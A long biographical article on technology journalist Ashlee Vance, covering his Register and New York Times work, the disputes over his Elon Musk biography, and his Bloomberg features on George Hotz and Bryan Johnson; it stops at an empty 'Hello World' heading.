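# Ashlee Vance: a career in technology journalism, from The Register to Core Memory

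## Who is Ashlee Vance, and how did he learn to cover Silicon Valley?

Ashlee Vance is an American journalist, author and film-maker who has covered Silicon Valley, the technology district south of San Francisco, since the early 2000s. Most readers know him for his biography of Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. The book came out in 2015 and has sold millions of copies. He has also hosted a television series about inventors around the world and produced documentaries, and he now runs his own media company. Nearly all the work that made his name is access reporting, which depends on subjects agreeing to long interviews or letting a reporter watch them work. But for most of his first decade as a journalist, he wrote about computer chips, servers and business software, subjects he had to teach himself.

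Ashlee Vance graduated from Pomona College in Claremont, California, in 2000. He wrote for The Register, a British technology news site, from March 2003 to August 2008, and published his first book, *Geek Silicon Valley*, in 2007. He moved to The New York Times in September 2008 and to the magazine Bloomberg Businessweek in January 2011. In 2015 he published his biography of Elon Musk and began work on *Hello World*, a Bloomberg video series on technology around the world that he wrote and hosted. *When the Heavens Went on Sale*, his book on commercial space companies, came out in May 2023, and HBO released a related documentary, *Wild Wild Space*, in July 2024. In January 2025 he left Bloomberg and founded Core Memory, a science and technology media company that publishes a newsletter, a podcast, videos and documentaries. He has also been working on a book about OpenAI, the company behind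 ChatGPT.

### Learning the machines

Vance was born in South Africa and grew up mostly in Texas. He had a degree in philosophy, according to Bloomberg's speaker biography for its 2016 technology conference, and no technical training. He told Max Raskin, in *Interview with Ashlee Vance*, that he was "not a techie person" in his youth, and that he had always wanted to build his own hardware but turned out to be "really bad at it". After college he spent much of his early twenties in the dive bars of the Tenderloin, a rough district of San Francisco, he told Hamish McKenzie in *Open Tab*.

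Vance became a specialist on the job. When he began writing about technology, he had to cover semiconductors, operating systems, databases and file systems, parts of computing that ordinary users never look at. He read semiconductor textbooks, installed Linux and Unix, two operating systems that engineers favour, on his own computer, and tried to learn how to run them by typing commands. He told Raskin that he is no world expert on the newest equipment, but this experience gave him some idea of what engineers complain about, much more than his philosophy degree did.

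At The Register, Vance almost needed this knowledge to do the job. The site wrote largely for people who ran computer systems for a living, and its irreverent house style assumed they already knew a lot. Vance covered IBM, Hewlett-Packard, Intel and Dell, and occasionally robots and Segway scooters. One of his earliest articles there, from 24 March 2003, was headlined "Sun adopts Write Once, Revise Anywhere license". Sun Microsystems made servers, the machines that hold a company's data and run its websites, and it had promoted its programming language Java with the slogan "write once, run anywhere". The article did not explain the joke for readers who didn't know the slogan.

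His farewell to The Register, on 21 August 2008, was headlined "Reg server and chip hack molested by Gray Lady". "Hack" is British slang for a journalist, and "the Gray Lady" is an old nickname for The New York Times, which had just hired him. According to TBPN Digest's *Ashlee Vance launches Core Memory* (2025), he later said that he was happiest writing in his Register voice, and that it came back as soon as he left Bloomberg.

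Vance's exact position at The Register is unclear. The Bloomberg biography lists him as "the editor" for five years, but other accounts describe him as a writer there. That title is probably a mistake, since an editor would be unlikely to sign off as a "server and chip hack."

In 2007 and 2008 he also hosted an audio podcast for the site, *Semi-Coherent Computing*, about enterprise computing, the equipment and software that large organisations buy. Episodes covered topics such as cooling data centres and blade servers, which are thin computers that slot side by side into a shared cabinet. One guest was the chip designer David Ditzel. According to a short biography on Edge, Ditzel had founded Transmeta in 1995 to build a processor that was partly software and could learn to run faster on less power. Vance was interviewing engineers at length years before podcasts became a standard part of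 a journalist's work, though his topics could only have drawn a small audience.

### *Geek Silicon Valley*

Vance's first book, *Geek Silicon Valley*, came out of the same interests. Globe Pequot, a publisher of travel guides, issued it in November 2007 as a 264-page paperback. It is written as a guidebook, with a driving route from San Francisco through Menlo Park, Palo Alto, Mountain View, Sunnyvale and Santa Clara to San Jose, and a history of each place. According to Margins' listing for the book, the stops include Google, Intel, Oracle and Stanford University, as well as NASA's Ames research centre, the biotechnology company Genentech and Santana Row, a shopping street in San Jose.

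*Geek Silicon Valley* is a tour arranged by town, but Vance also covers the region's long history. According to Simon & Schuster's description, the story starts with the radio and electronics enthusiasts of the early 1900s, half a century before anyone in the region made a silicon chip. Barnes & Noble's listing advertises profiles of the people behind the processor, the computer and the internet, and of failed start-ups as well as successful ones. These sales descriptions show what Vance thought a visitor should look at, but not how well he covered it.

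Seven years later he was still giving the tour, this time to a writer from his old college for Pomona College Magazine's *Digital History* (2014). They went round the Computer History Museum in Mountain View, across the street from his house. He said computing moves so fast that people do not stop to document it. He thought the Cray-1, a 1976 supercomputer with 60 miles of hand-threaded wire and a leather bench around it, had more character than modern machines. At an early Google server rack that sagged in the middle, he explained that the young company could afford only cheap parts, so it had to write software that kept working when a disk or chip failed. The explanation is short, and the sagging rack makes it easy to remember.

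Vance is as fond of the engineers as of the hardware. He met McKenzie at Fred's Place, a bar in Mountain View about a mile from the old site of Fairchild Semiconductor, one of the first chip companies. Vance says engineers from rival firms drank in such bars and could not resist revealing how they had solved a problem that was holding everyone up, which moved the whole industry forward. He thinks people at competing AI companies do much the same today at hot yoga. His account is affectionate and perhaps rosy, since the secrets belonged to the engineers' employers. If it is accurate, a patient listener who knows something about the subject can learn a great deal about the industry.

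### The New York Times and the article on R

In September 2008 Vance joined the Times as a technology reporter in Silicon Valley, writing for the newspaper and for Bits, its technology blog. His subjects changed less than his audience, and he now had to explain them to readers who had no experience of servers and no interest in them. An article from his fifth month, about a programming language for statisticians called R, is a useful example of how he did this because many experts responded to it publicly. Some reference works place the piece in his Register years, but it ran in the Times, also under the title *R, the Software, Finds Fans in Data Analysts* (2009), on page B6 of the New York edition of 7 January.

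R is a tool for analysing data. Users type commands to organise figures, run calculations and draw graphs. In *Data Analysts Captivated by R's Power* (2009), Vance reported that it was becoming the common language of analysts in universities and at companies such as Google, Pfizer, Bank of America and Shell. Statisticians with little training in programming found it easy to use, he wrote, and it was open-source, so anyone could use and modify it free of charge. Users had written add-ons, or "packages", and one website held close to 1,600 of them, including one for analysing speech, one for studying the human genome and dozens for financial derivatives. People who knew the software well estimated that nearly 250,000 people used it regularly.

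Vance then told how Ross Ihaka and Robert Gentleman, statistics professors at the University of Auckland, began R. They wanted something better for their students and came up with the idea in a hallway conversation. They worked on it together from about 1991, one typing while the other did the thinking, as Gentleman put it, and released the code in 1996. Ihaka said that if they had tried to sell it, they would have sold five copies.

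Vance contrasted them with SAS Institute, a private company with more than $2 billion in annual revenue, whose statistical software had long been the usual choice of scholars and corporate managers. A Pfizer statistician told him that traffic on SAS's message boards was falling. Anne Milley, a marketing director at SAS, replied that R served a niche, and said of SAS customers who build aircraft engines, "I am happy they are not using freeware when I get on a jet."

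Statisticians generally liked the article but laughed at one line, in which Vance wrote that some who knew R thought of it as a much more powerful Excel, Microsoft's spreadsheet program. Kieran Healy (2009), in *R in The New York Times*, wondered whether Professor Ripley, an eminent R developer, had spilled his tea. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2009), in *R in the news*, agreed with most of the article but remarked that he had not known R had spreadsheet capabilities. A spreadsheet user looks at cells of numbers, while an R user writes instructions that act on whole columns or tables at once, often without displaying them. One commenter on Gelman's blog called R the furthest thing from Excel for this reason, though another thought the comparison reasonable, since both calculate with arrays.

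In *New York Times Article*, a post to the R mailing list, Kingsford Jones (2009) guessed that the line about Excel was effective advertising because managers would take it in while skimming past everything else. Jones was probably right, since the comparison gave newspaper readers somewhere to start. It would have been better still if Vance had named somebody who made it.

A more serious complaint, and a reasonable one, was about credit. In a message that Ajay (2009) answered on the same list, Robert Wilkins protested that the commands R users type came from S, a language designed by an earlier generation at AT&T, and that a lay reader would think R was a brand-new invention. Vance gave S a couple of paragraphs and interviewed John Chambers, who helped develop it at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm. But he presented S as a separate project that had failed to catch on, and did not tell readers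 that R had taken over its design.

Most of the anger went to SAS. Marc Schwartz (2009), in *R in the NY Times*, found the word "freeware" condescending and credited Vance with using open-source terms consistently. (Freeware costs nothing, but users of open-source software can also inspect and change the code.) Douglas Bates (2009), in a message with the same title, was gentler. Bates thought that people who sell software cannot make sense of open source because they look for a product with a market share, whereas R is a community.

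Milley answered two days after the article, in SAS's *This post is rated R* (2009). She wrote that some detail is lost when a 30-minute interview is cut to a quote or two. She said she had meant that SAS tested, documented and supported its software, while the quality of R packages was uneven and a faulty one could mislead even an expert. This is a much better argument than the one about the jet, and informed people argued both sides. A commenter under her post quoted SAS's licence, which offered the software without warranty of any kind. Another pointed out that a statistician at the US drug regulator had used R in 2007 to review the safety of the diabetes drug Avandia. On Gelman's blog, however, several people who didn't like SAS conceded that it handled very large data sets far better than R. One person there who routinely checked results in two programs reported that whenever R and its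 rival Stata disagreed, R had been wrong.

Hardly any of this was in the Times. Vance quoted Milley's liveliest remark but left out her strongest point, if she made it to him. Quoting her was fair enough, and she later apologised for the remark in the comments under her post. But a manager who read the article would have learned why people loved R and very little about its shortcomings. Vance's own sympathies may have played a part. He told Raskin that he comes from an "old school" that appreciates open-source software and refuses to own an iPhone "on freedom principles".

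The replies also show some of how he did the reporting. Gelman recalled that Vance had contacted him some weeks earlier. A commenter from REvolution Computing, a company with its own version of R, wrote that the firm had referred Vance to several of its customers and was sorry not to be mentioned. Business journalists commonly ask vendors for contacts, but the customers they find this way tend to be satisfied ones.

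Vance followed up on 16 February. *SAS Warms to Open-Source One Letter at a Time* (2009) reported that SAS would support R in one of its products, so that data could pass between the two. A SAS press release of 23 March, which R-bloggers' *The Power to … What did you say?* cited a year later, offered R integration "to support analytical innovation". Many SAS customers already used R, as Milley had written in January, and the company had its own reasons to keep them, so although the timing is suggestive, it would be a stretch to credit Vance's coverage with the change.

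While Vance was at the Times, Musk was "never really on my radar", he later told Sneha Abraham (2016) in *The Full Elon*. He saw Musk as a run-of-the-mill techno-utopian who promised wonderful things and did not deliver them, and he still held that opinion when he left the newspaper at the end of 2010. In January 2011 he joined Bloomberg Businessweek as a technology writer.

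## How did he write the Elon Musk biography, and how did it hold up?

Vance changed his mind about Musk in 2012. Within a few months, SpaceX flew a supply capsule to the International Space Station and brought it home, and Tesla delivered the Model S, an electric car that impressed even Detroit's carmakers. Vance went to see for himself and wrote a BusinessWeek cover story, *Elon Musk, the 21st Century Industrialist* (2012). It opens in an old hangar in Los Angeles, where Musk gathered Tesla's engineers on Fridays to look for flaws in their designs. But the SpaceX factory won Vance over. He told Abraham that workers there were mass-producing rockets, when he had expected to find people cobbling together a single one. After interviewing Musk for the article, Vance wanted to write a book about him.

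### The refusal and the dinners

Vance emailed Musk to ask whether he would cooperate on a biography. Musk replied that he had turned down other writers and that the time wasn't right. He also said he wanted to write his own book, Vance told Vice. Vance sold the project to a publisher anyway, thinking this would force Musk to cooperate. He pitched the book to Musk for an hour at Tesla's headquarters, but two days later Musk refused again. Vance went for an eight-mile run, thought about giving up, and decided to interview everybody else.

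This took 18 months and about 200 interviews, with friends, relatives, former employees and old enemies from PayPal, the payments company Musk had helped to build. (When he spoke to McKenzie in 2026, Vance rounded this up to two years and hundreds of people.) Vance's accounts of Musk's behavior during this period do not quite agree. He told Abraham that people asked Musk for permission to talk, that Musk gave it to all of them, and that "nobody turned me down". A year earlier he had told Vice that Musk was blocking access to the Tesla and SpaceX veterans who knew the best stories. Most likely Musk let friends and former staff talk but held back people who still worked for him.

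Musk also kept dealing with Vance as a reporter. In August 2013 Musk announced the Hyperloop, a plan to send passengers between cities through a low-pressure tube. Vance writes in *Elon Musk* that Musk told him about it before anyone else outside Musk's inner circle, and that the two exchanged emails and calls before the announcement. Businessweek had the first story. By Vance's dates, the announcement came in the middle of the 18 months.

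Then Musk called Vance at home. According to the book, Musk said he could either make Vance's life very difficult or help him. He would help if he could read the text before publication and add footnotes where he thought it was wrong, but he would not alter the text itself. Vance's later accounts describe a larger demand. In 2016 he told Abraham that Musk had wanted "control of the book and everything", and in 2026 he told McKenzie that Musk had asked to make changes. The book's version is the safest to rely on because it is the earliest and the one Musk read.

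Vance would not let Musk add even footnotes. Musk "has his version of the truth", Vance writes, and he dreaded notes thirty pages long. They met at a seafood restaurant to settle the matter. Vance had prepared a 45-minute speech on why Musk should give him everything and get no control in return, but after a couple of minutes Musk said, "Okay." Musk gave Vance access to his executives, friends and family, and agreed to have dinner with him once a month for as long as the book took.

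Only Vance has described the refusals, the phone call and the bargain over dinner. The interviews are hard to doubt, since the book quotes Musk at length and his later complaints were about particular stories. In 2017 Musk also confirmed their disagreement over fact-checking, complaining that Vance had never had the book independently checked, "despite my request that he do so".

Vance and Musk talked for roughly 40 hours. In the first three interviews Musk mostly repeated what he always told reporters, and he opened up at about the fourth. The biography was still unauthorised, because Musk had no control over the text. Vance thinks Musk's early refusal probably helped. He had originally hoped to observe both companies from the inside, he said in The Register's *It’s irrelevant whether Elon Musk is a dick or not* (2015), and "that book would have made people vomit." He is probably right,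 because by the time Musk sat down with him, Vance could compare his answers with those of 200 other people, many of whom no longer depended on Musk for a living.

### What is in the book

*Elon Musk: Tesla, SpaceX, and the Quest for a Fantastic Future* came out on 19 May 2015. It covers Musk's childhood in Pretoria, his move to Canada, and his time at Zip2 (his first company), PayPal, SpaceX, Tesla and the solar-panel installer SolarCity.

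In the first chapter, Vance argues that Silicon Valley lost its nerve after the dotcom crash and put its cleverest people to work on apps and advertisements. Musk instead put $100 million into SpaceX, $70 million into Tesla and $10 million into SolarCity, and applied the habits of a software company to rockets and cars. Vance compares him to Thomas Edison but warns that Musk could be "an exploded rocket or massive Tesla recall away from collapse." Vance told The Register that he wrote the book partly to shame younger entrepreneurs.

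Vance is at his best on engineering, where his years of reading semiconductor textbooks helped him. He describes how Tesla's engineers, at a party on 4 July 2005, decided to find out what happened when their batteries caught fire. They taped twenty together and heated them, and the bundle went up "like a cluster of bottle rockets". Their sports car, the Roadster, was going to carry nearly 7,000, so Tesla set up a six-person team that blew up thousands more until it knew how to stop a fire spreading from one cell to the next. His account makes clear why the battery pack was hard to build and why it later gave Tesla a lead over its rivals.

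His forecasts have held up less well. He wrote that within ten years SpaceX might be launching every day and taking people to "dozens of habitats" in space. In 2025 people were living on two space stations, the International Space Station and China's Tiangong. He also reported, without much scepticism, that SpaceX wanted to fly a crew by 2016, but its first crewed flight was on 30 May 2020.

The book's biggest news was that Musk had nearly sold Tesla to Google, a story Businessweek ran as an excerpt a month before publication. In early 2013 Model S orders had slumped and Tesla had about two weeks' cash left, according to CNNMoney (2015). Musk proposed to his friend Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, that Google buy the company for about $6 billion. Fox Business' *Google Nearly Bought Tesla in 2013* reports, citing the excerpt, that Page shook hands on the outline of a deal and formal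 talks began. Then Tesla's staff turned enough preorders into sales to produce the company's first quarterly profit, announced on 8 May, and the two sides dropped the idea. Google declined to comment on what it called rumour. Musk later demanded to know who had told Vance, which suggests the story was true.

Page also appears in the book's opening scene. Before Musk and Vance had started negotiating, Musk told Vance he was lying awake at night worrying that Page might be building "a fleet of artificial-intelligence-enhanced robots capable of destroying mankind". That wording is Vance's summary. The words he quotes from Musk are milder: "I'm really worried about this," "I'm not as optimistic," and "He could produce something evil by accident." Musk considered Page a close friend with good intentions, but feared that Page's good nature led him to assume machines would always do as people wished.

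Vance interviewed Page for the book but doesn't include a reply from him in the scene. Page found it "sort of funny" that Musk, who often slept at friends' houses, was "kind of homeless", a remark that Thier (2023) recalled after the friendship had ended. Vance treats the dinner as comedy, describing Musk devouring lobster in squid ink, and complains that it took a while to get him off the "doom-and-gloom talk". He also doesn't explain where Musk's fear came from. Walter Isaacson did so in a Time excerpt from his own 2023 biography of Musk. Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, had visited SpaceX and told Musk to add AI to his list of threats to civilisation. Musk was silent for almost a minute, then invested $5 million in DeepMind to keep an eye on it. A few weeks later, he described the company to Page.

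### The disputes

Vance credits the founding of Tesla to Martin Eberhard and Marc Tarpenning, two engineers who had made an early electronic book reader, although Musk has long insisted that he founded it. They incorporated the company on 1 July 2003, after Eberhard had thought of the name, and went looking for investors in January 2004. Musk put in $6.5 million and became chairman and largest shareholder. Vance told McKenzie that he warned Musk while checking facts that the book would credit the two engineers, and that Musk said he understood but complained about it again when he read the book. The dates clearly support Vance's account. The book also shows Musk trying to get an electric sports car built before he met the pair, and Vance says Tesla would "definitely not" exist without him.

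Musk also complained to Vance about a passage on SpaceX in which an engineer says Musk takes too much credit for other people's work. Vance answered that the engineer was entitled to an opinion. That answer is a little too easy, because a biographer chooses which opinions to print, but Vance also printed many favorable ones. One engineer describes Musk cornering specialists in the factory and quizzing them until he had learned ninety per cent of what they knew. Another, Steve Davis, got a quote of $120,000 for a part that helped steer a rocket. Musk laughed and gave him a budget of $5,000, and Davis spent nine months building one for $3,900. Readers are more likely to finish the book thinking Musk is a serious engineer than a fraud.

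The argument over Musk's assistant, Mary Beth Brown, was more bitter. Vance writes that in early 2014, after more than a decade of working for Musk, she asked to be paid on a par with SpaceX's top executives. Musk told her to take two weeks off while he did her job to see how hard it was. When she came back, he told her he no longer needed her. The story caused little trouble until August 2017, when Business Insider retold it as career advice in an article that Fortune republished as *Elon Musk Gave His Assistant a 2-week Test* (2017).

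Musk then called Vance's story about his assistant, Brown, "total nonsense". According to Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Once Fired His Assistant Of 12 Years*, he tweeted that the growing company had needed several specialists instead of one generalist, that Brown had left with 52 weeks' salary and some stock, and that Vance "never actually ran this story by me or my assistant."

The last claim is hard to reconcile with the book. In the main text, Vance gives Musk's explanation that Brown had grown too comfortable speaking for him and needed a life of her own, and notes that she declined several interview requests. *Elon Musk Reportedly Fired His Assistant After She Asked for a Raise* (Clarendon, 2021) quotes a footnote from the book in which Musk describes telling Brown to take two weeks' holiday while he assessed whether she deserved the money, and concluding that the relationship "was not going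 to work anymore." According to the footnote, he also offered her another job. Unless Vance made up the quotation, Musk had discussed the story with him and confirmed the main part of it. Musk's former wife Justine found the story believable, but she learned it from Vance's book, so she is not a second source. It is still uncertain why Musk let Brown go, and his later explanation could also be true.

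A quotation about childbirth is less well supported. Vance writes that an employee missed a work event to see his child born, and that Musk sent him an email beginning "That is no excuse. I am extremely disappointed." CNNMoney's *Elon Musk* (2015) reported that Musk denied on Twitter ever writing or saying this and called it "total BS & hurtful". Vance stood by his reporting but admitted to Vice that he had never seen the email and had relied on the employee, whom he did not name. He added that the email dated from 2008, when Tesla was close to bankruptcy and wanted everyone at work all the time. The employee may well have remembered it correctly, but the book quotes the email as if Vance had seen it. He should have told readers that the words came from memory.

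The Register (2015) reported that Musk denied one other line, in which he tells an investor that he has the mentality of a samurai and would rather commit seppuku, or ritual suicide, than fail. Here it is one man's word against another's. Both quotations were among 22 that The Washington Post had picked out of the book, and Musk tweeted that two of the 22 needed correcting. In 2017 he was harsher and called the book "mostly correct, but also rife with errors". He also said, in a tweet that Teslarati reproduced, that it contained dozens of bogus or half-true anecdotes, of which "maybe 5 to 10" mattered.

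### "95% accurate"

Vance told McKenzie that he sent Musk a PDF of the book before publication, but only once copies were on their way to shops and it was too late to stop it. He woke to a stream of emails from Musk, who was reacting to the book as he read it. Musk was upset about what it said on Tesla and SpaceX, and about a used BMW that he and his brother Kimbal each claimed to have paid for. After a couple of days he wrote that the book was 95% accurate. Vance says he kept this email in case Musk sued. He has not published it, but he told Vice in 2015 that Musk had called the book "well done and accurate", and McKenzie remembers hearing about the 95% figure at the time.

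Then the Post published its list, much of it about what Musk was like to work for. Vance says Musk hadn't minded this side of the book when he read it, and was even rather proud of being a tough boss. Vance guesses that Musk now worried about recruitment, because Tesla was beginning to face competition for staff. The emails turned into threats, including "I'm going to destroy your life." A friend inside Tesla told Vance that Musk had asked him to find the world's best libel lawyer. Vance also believes, though he has never confirmed it, that Musk asked whether someone could buy up every copy of the book. Vance thought a lawsuit would be wonderful publicity, but he also feared it would bankrupt him.

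This account comes only from Vance, who has told it many times, and some of the details are inconsistent. In 2026 he said that Musk got the PDF less than a week before the book went on sale and that the Post's list followed about a week later, but Musk was already denying quotations from the list on 12 May, a week before publication. The version Vance gave Abraham, with a couple of weeks between the email and the press coverage, fits the dates better. Vance also remembered Musk as worth about $4 billion at the time, but in the book he put it at $10 billion.

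Vance and Musk did not speak for about three years. Vance occasionally sent a note congratulating Musk on a launch but heard nothing useful back. He largely stopped covering Musk's companies, a big loss for a reporter who knew them so well. In 2018 Musk rang him in New Zealand, joked about the FBI raid there on the internet entrepreneur Kim Dotcom, and invited him to speak to the staff who had just got Tesla through its production crisis, since few people knew the company's history as well. Neither man mentioned the quarrel. Musk later sent him a message saying, in effect, that he now understood what the book had done. By the time Vance spoke to Raskin, he and Musk were texting every couple of weeks and meeting while he reported on Neuralink, Musk's brain-computer interface company, and he expected to write another book about Musk.

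### Sales, reviews and Isaacson

The book was a New York Times bestseller. While interviewing Vance, McKenzie put its sales at "6 or 7 million copies", and Vance did not correct him. Because this is an interviewer's estimate rather than a publisher's figure, it is safest to say only that the book sold millions.

Most reviewers liked the biography. The New York Times called it "smart, light on its feet" (quoted in Weiss, *Scripted drama about Elon Musk and SpaceX blasting off at HBO*), and City Journal found it "lively and sympathetic". The New York Review of Books' reviewer was less enthusiastic, calling the book "chatty" and Musk "emotionally bankrupt". The reviewer suspected that such books need a monster, and asked whether this one would be "half as thrilling if its protagonist were not a colossal jerk". The question is a good one, because Vance tends to excuse Musk's cruelty. He writes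 that when Musk abuses his employees and works them to exhaustion, people understand it as part of the plan to reach Mars. Some of the employees he quotes disagreed, including one who said that Musk used people like ammunition and then threw them away.

Eight years later, Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* returned to the book to find out how someone so clever could make such bad decisions, and judged that Musk had not changed since Vance described him. The review also exaggerates one of the book's stories, describing Musk as giving $100,000 to J.B. Straubel, the battery engineer who became Tesla's technology chief. In the book, Straubel was looking for $100,000 and Musk promised him $10,000.

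Isaacson got the access that Vance had first asked for. He shadowed Musk for about two years and saw for himself what Vance had mostly heard from other people. The employees in Vance's book remember Musk tearing into them. In an interview for Apple News, Isaacson said a darkness came over Musk every couple of days, and Musk would then coldly take apart whoever was in front of him without ever shouting. Isaacson could also cover the period from the summer of 2017 to the autumn of 2018, which the Los Angeles Times (2023) singled out as the worst of Musk's life. Much of it fell during Musk's long stretch of not speaking to Vance.

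Even so, Isaacson's judgement of Musk is not obviously better than Vance's. He ends by arguing that it is hard to pull out the dark strands of a character without unravelling the whole cloth, which is close to what Vance concluded in 2015. The Washington Post's review, excerpted on Book Marks, was favourable but allowed that Isaacson may not have pinned Musk down satisfyingly. Vance, who is hardly a neutral critic, told Raskin that he had not read Isaacson's book, that the excerpts he had seen seemed to be "parroting" his own, and that seeing someone else take on the subject annoyed him. Isaacson is the better guide to Musk's moods and later life, but Vance's book is still the one to read first on how SpaceX and Tesla came to work at all.

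In October 2020 HBO was developing a six-part drama called *SpaceX* from Vance's book, with the actor Channing Tatum as an executive producer. According to TheWrap's *HBO Limited Series About Elon Musk’s SpaceX in the Works*, the series would follow the engineers who built and launched the company's first rocket to reach orbit from a remote Pacific island, and finish with the crewed flight of May 2020, five years after the book ends. Ushe (2020) reported that Musk was not involved at that point and that HBO had given no cast or production dates. The series does not appear to have been made.

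## What did he make in fourteen years at Bloomberg?

Vance wrote the Musk biography while working full-time at Bloomberg Businessweek, but he told McKenzie that Bloomberg paid him well to do whatever he wanted. He could go to Ukraine for two weeks without asking anyone, then take a year to file the story, and nobody complained. He thinks he may have been the last magazine writer with such an arrangement.

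He used this freedom to avoid much of what other technology reporters covered. In June 2015 he told the Longform podcast that he didn't write about apps and tried to "run away from the consumer stuff". He preferred writing about factories that employed tens of thousands of people. One of his first Businessweek features, *This Tech Bubble Is Different* (2011), shows the same impatience with consumer technology. In it Jeff Hammerbacher, who had built Facebook's data team, complains that the best minds of his generation are "thinking about how to make people click ads". People still quote the line, often without knowing its source.

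He wrote features about a plan to supply the planet with internet from satellites, but also about lighter subjects, such as the software billionaire Larry Ellison's spending on American tennis and the devoted players of *Eve Online*, a space-battle game from Iceland. He seems to look for odd people with large ambitions. "I just love eccentric people," he told Raskin. Two of his best-known features from these years are about men experimenting at home, George Hotz on his car and Bryan Johnson on his own body.

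### George Hotz's car

Hotz was a 26-year-old hacker in San Francisco who bought an Acura ILX in October 2015 and began making it drive itself. Jalopnik's *The First Guy To Hack An iPhone Built His Own Autonomous Car* explains that he first plugged a Linux computer into the network connecting the car's electronics, and used a joystick to operate the steering, throttle and brakes through it. Then he added cameras and a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with a laser. The software learned from his driving instead of following rules written for every situation on the road. After about ten hours of this, it could keep the car going along a highway, but city streets were still too complicated for it.

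Bloomberg filmed Vance riding in Hotz's self-driving car. Motherboard reported that Hotz didn't tell Vance beforehand that the system had worked for the first time that morning. On Interstate 280 the car veered close to an SUV before correcting itself. Vance later took a turn at the wheel, put his hands behind his head and said, "This is driving, man." The film is very entertaining, but testing the car on a public road was reckless, and one good ride is almost no evidence that a self-driving car is safe.

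The article, published on 16 December 2015, caused trouble because Hotz criticized Mobileye, the Israeli company that supplied driver-assistance chips to Tesla, BMW, General Motors and many others. He called its technology "absurd" and said he would beat it with off-the-shelf electronics. Vance also quoted emails in which Musk suggested that Hotz work at Tesla. Business Insider's *Elon Musk refutes Bloomberg's story on self-driving tech, calling it 'inaccurate'* repeats the offer, a "multimillion-dollar bonus" payable as soon as Tesla stopped using Mobileye. Hotz turned Musk down. Investors betting against Mobileye seized on the article, and the shares fell 7.24% that day, as Korosec (2015) reported in *Tesla*.

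Tesla's *Correction to article* (2015), published that evening, argues that a system like Hotz's might work as a demonstration on a known stretch of road, but would then need enormous resources to debug over millions of miles. It says that getting a machine to be right 99% of the time is fairly easy, but getting it to 99.9999% is "vastly more difficult". Musk, who had fallen out with Vance over the biography that spring, tweeted that Vance's article was inaccurate.

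Tesla was right about the engineering, but its "correction" disputes only one claim in the article, that Tesla had merely repackaged a supplier's technology. It doesn't mention the emails or the bonus. Tesla also promised to keep using Mobileye's chip, which it called the best in the world. Seven months later the two companies parted, and Fortune (2016) could not establish which one had ended the partnership. There is no sign that Hotz caused the split. Even so, Vance's article gave readers a better idea of what Musk was considering than Tesla's statement did.

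The Truth About Cars' *George Hotz and Our Self-Driving Future* (2015) found more specific faults. Vance had called Hotz the first person to hack the iPhone, but a researcher who worked on the phone in 2007 said that others had hacked it earlier and that Hotz was the first to free it from AT&T's network. Hotz complained that Bloomberg had "missed the point" about the lidar. He used it only to gather training data and switched it off when the car drove itself, which it did using one camera and the radar that came with the Acura. The error mattered because lidar was by far the most expensive sort of sensor, and Hotz's whole case was that his system could be cheap. He also admitted that the system could not yet cope with heavy rain, because he hadn't taught it to recognise windscreen wipers.

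In 2016 Hotz's company, Comma.ai, released its software as an open-source project called Openpilot. Zaleski's *This Man Wants To Open Source Your Car* (2017) describes an Acura cruising outside San Francisco at 55 miles an hour with a smartphone under the mirror as its camera. The company later began selling a device that runs Openpilot on many ordinary cars. The system still needs an attentive driver, so the phrase "self-driving car" in Vance's headline was an overstatement.

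### Bryan Johnson and *Don't Die*

Vance had covered Bryan Johnson for years before writing the feature that made Johnson famous. Johnson had sold his payments company, Braintree, to PayPal in 2013 and later worked on brain-computer interfaces. With his new project, Blueprint, he was trying to reverse his own ageing through diet, exercise, drugs and constant measurement.

In January 2025, Vance described in Core Memory how he reported the story, and his account is a good illustration of how he gets people to disclose things. Johnson didn't want to say what the programme cost. Vance told him the figure was crucial because readers would be curious about anyone who spent more on his body than the basketball player LeBron James, who was said to spend $1 million a year. After some back and forth, Johnson agreed to reveal that he spent about $2 million. He had already talked openly about depression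 and suicidal thoughts, but during fact-checking he grew nervous about a device that counted his erections at night, a detail Vance kept in the story.

The feature appeared on 25 January 2023, and *A 45-year-old tech CEO is spending millions a year to be 18* (Mikhail, 2023) summarised it the next day. Johnson had a team of 30 doctors, ate 1,977 vegan calories a day and took two dozen supplements and medicines at five in the morning. The doctors' tests put his heart at 37 years old, his skin at 28 and his lungs at 18. But the full article gave readers no reason to think that Johnson had beaten ageing. Vance also reported that Johnson had injected fat into his face and had an allergic reaction that left him looking like "a big, swollen porcelain doll". He quoted the lead doctor, Oliver Zolman, as saying, "We have not achieved any remarkable results."

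Many more people encountered the story second-hand. Johnson and his marketing chief, Kate Tolo, had spent months trying to interest people online in Blueprint, without success. After Vance's article was published, hundreds of websites copied it and morning television programmes around the world discussed it. Johnson had been petrified the day before publication, but he began posting cheerfully about his erections. Vance had expected the ridicule to destroy Johnson. Two years later, Mikhail (2025) dated Johnson's global following to the Bloomberg feature.

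Film directors wrote to Vance within a day. He chose to work with Chris Smith, who had made *Fyre*, about a fraudulent music festival. In Fequiere's *Meet Bryan Johnson, The Man Who Wants to Live Forever* (2025), Smith gave Netflix a slightly different account, saying he contacted Johnson very late, after 65 other production companies had. If so, having Vance as a partner probably helped. Smith, Vance and Daniel Koehler produced *Don't Die: The Man Who Wants to Live Forever*, which came out on Netflix on 1 January 2025.

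Critics liked watching Johnson more than they liked the film's questioning. The A.V. Club's *Don't Die* gave it a C+ and praised it for making Johnson human, but called Vance's appearances "half-sketched" and said he could have explained how Johnson fitted into a wider fashion among rich men. Venable, in *I Watched Netflix's Don't Die Documentary, And I Have One Big Bone*, complained that Smith had not challenged Johnson enough on the science. *Don't Die Netflix* (Minow, 2025) notes that an expert does say on camera that Johnson tries so many treatments at once that nobody can tell which ones do anything. But the film spends much more time on Johnson's relationship with his teenage son.

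Vance isn't very interested in the scientific objection either. In his 2025 essay he calls Blueprint "closer to performance art and philosophy", and says that as religions go, one about eating well and sleeping properly is far from the worst. That is a fair reading of Johnson as a character, but less satisfactory as journalism about a man who was by then selling supplements and ageing tests to the public. Vance had also become a producer of a film that depended on Johnson's cooperation. He is open about this, and about finding Johnson's way of life too rigid for himself, but readers of the essay should keep his role in the film in mind.

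### *Hello World*

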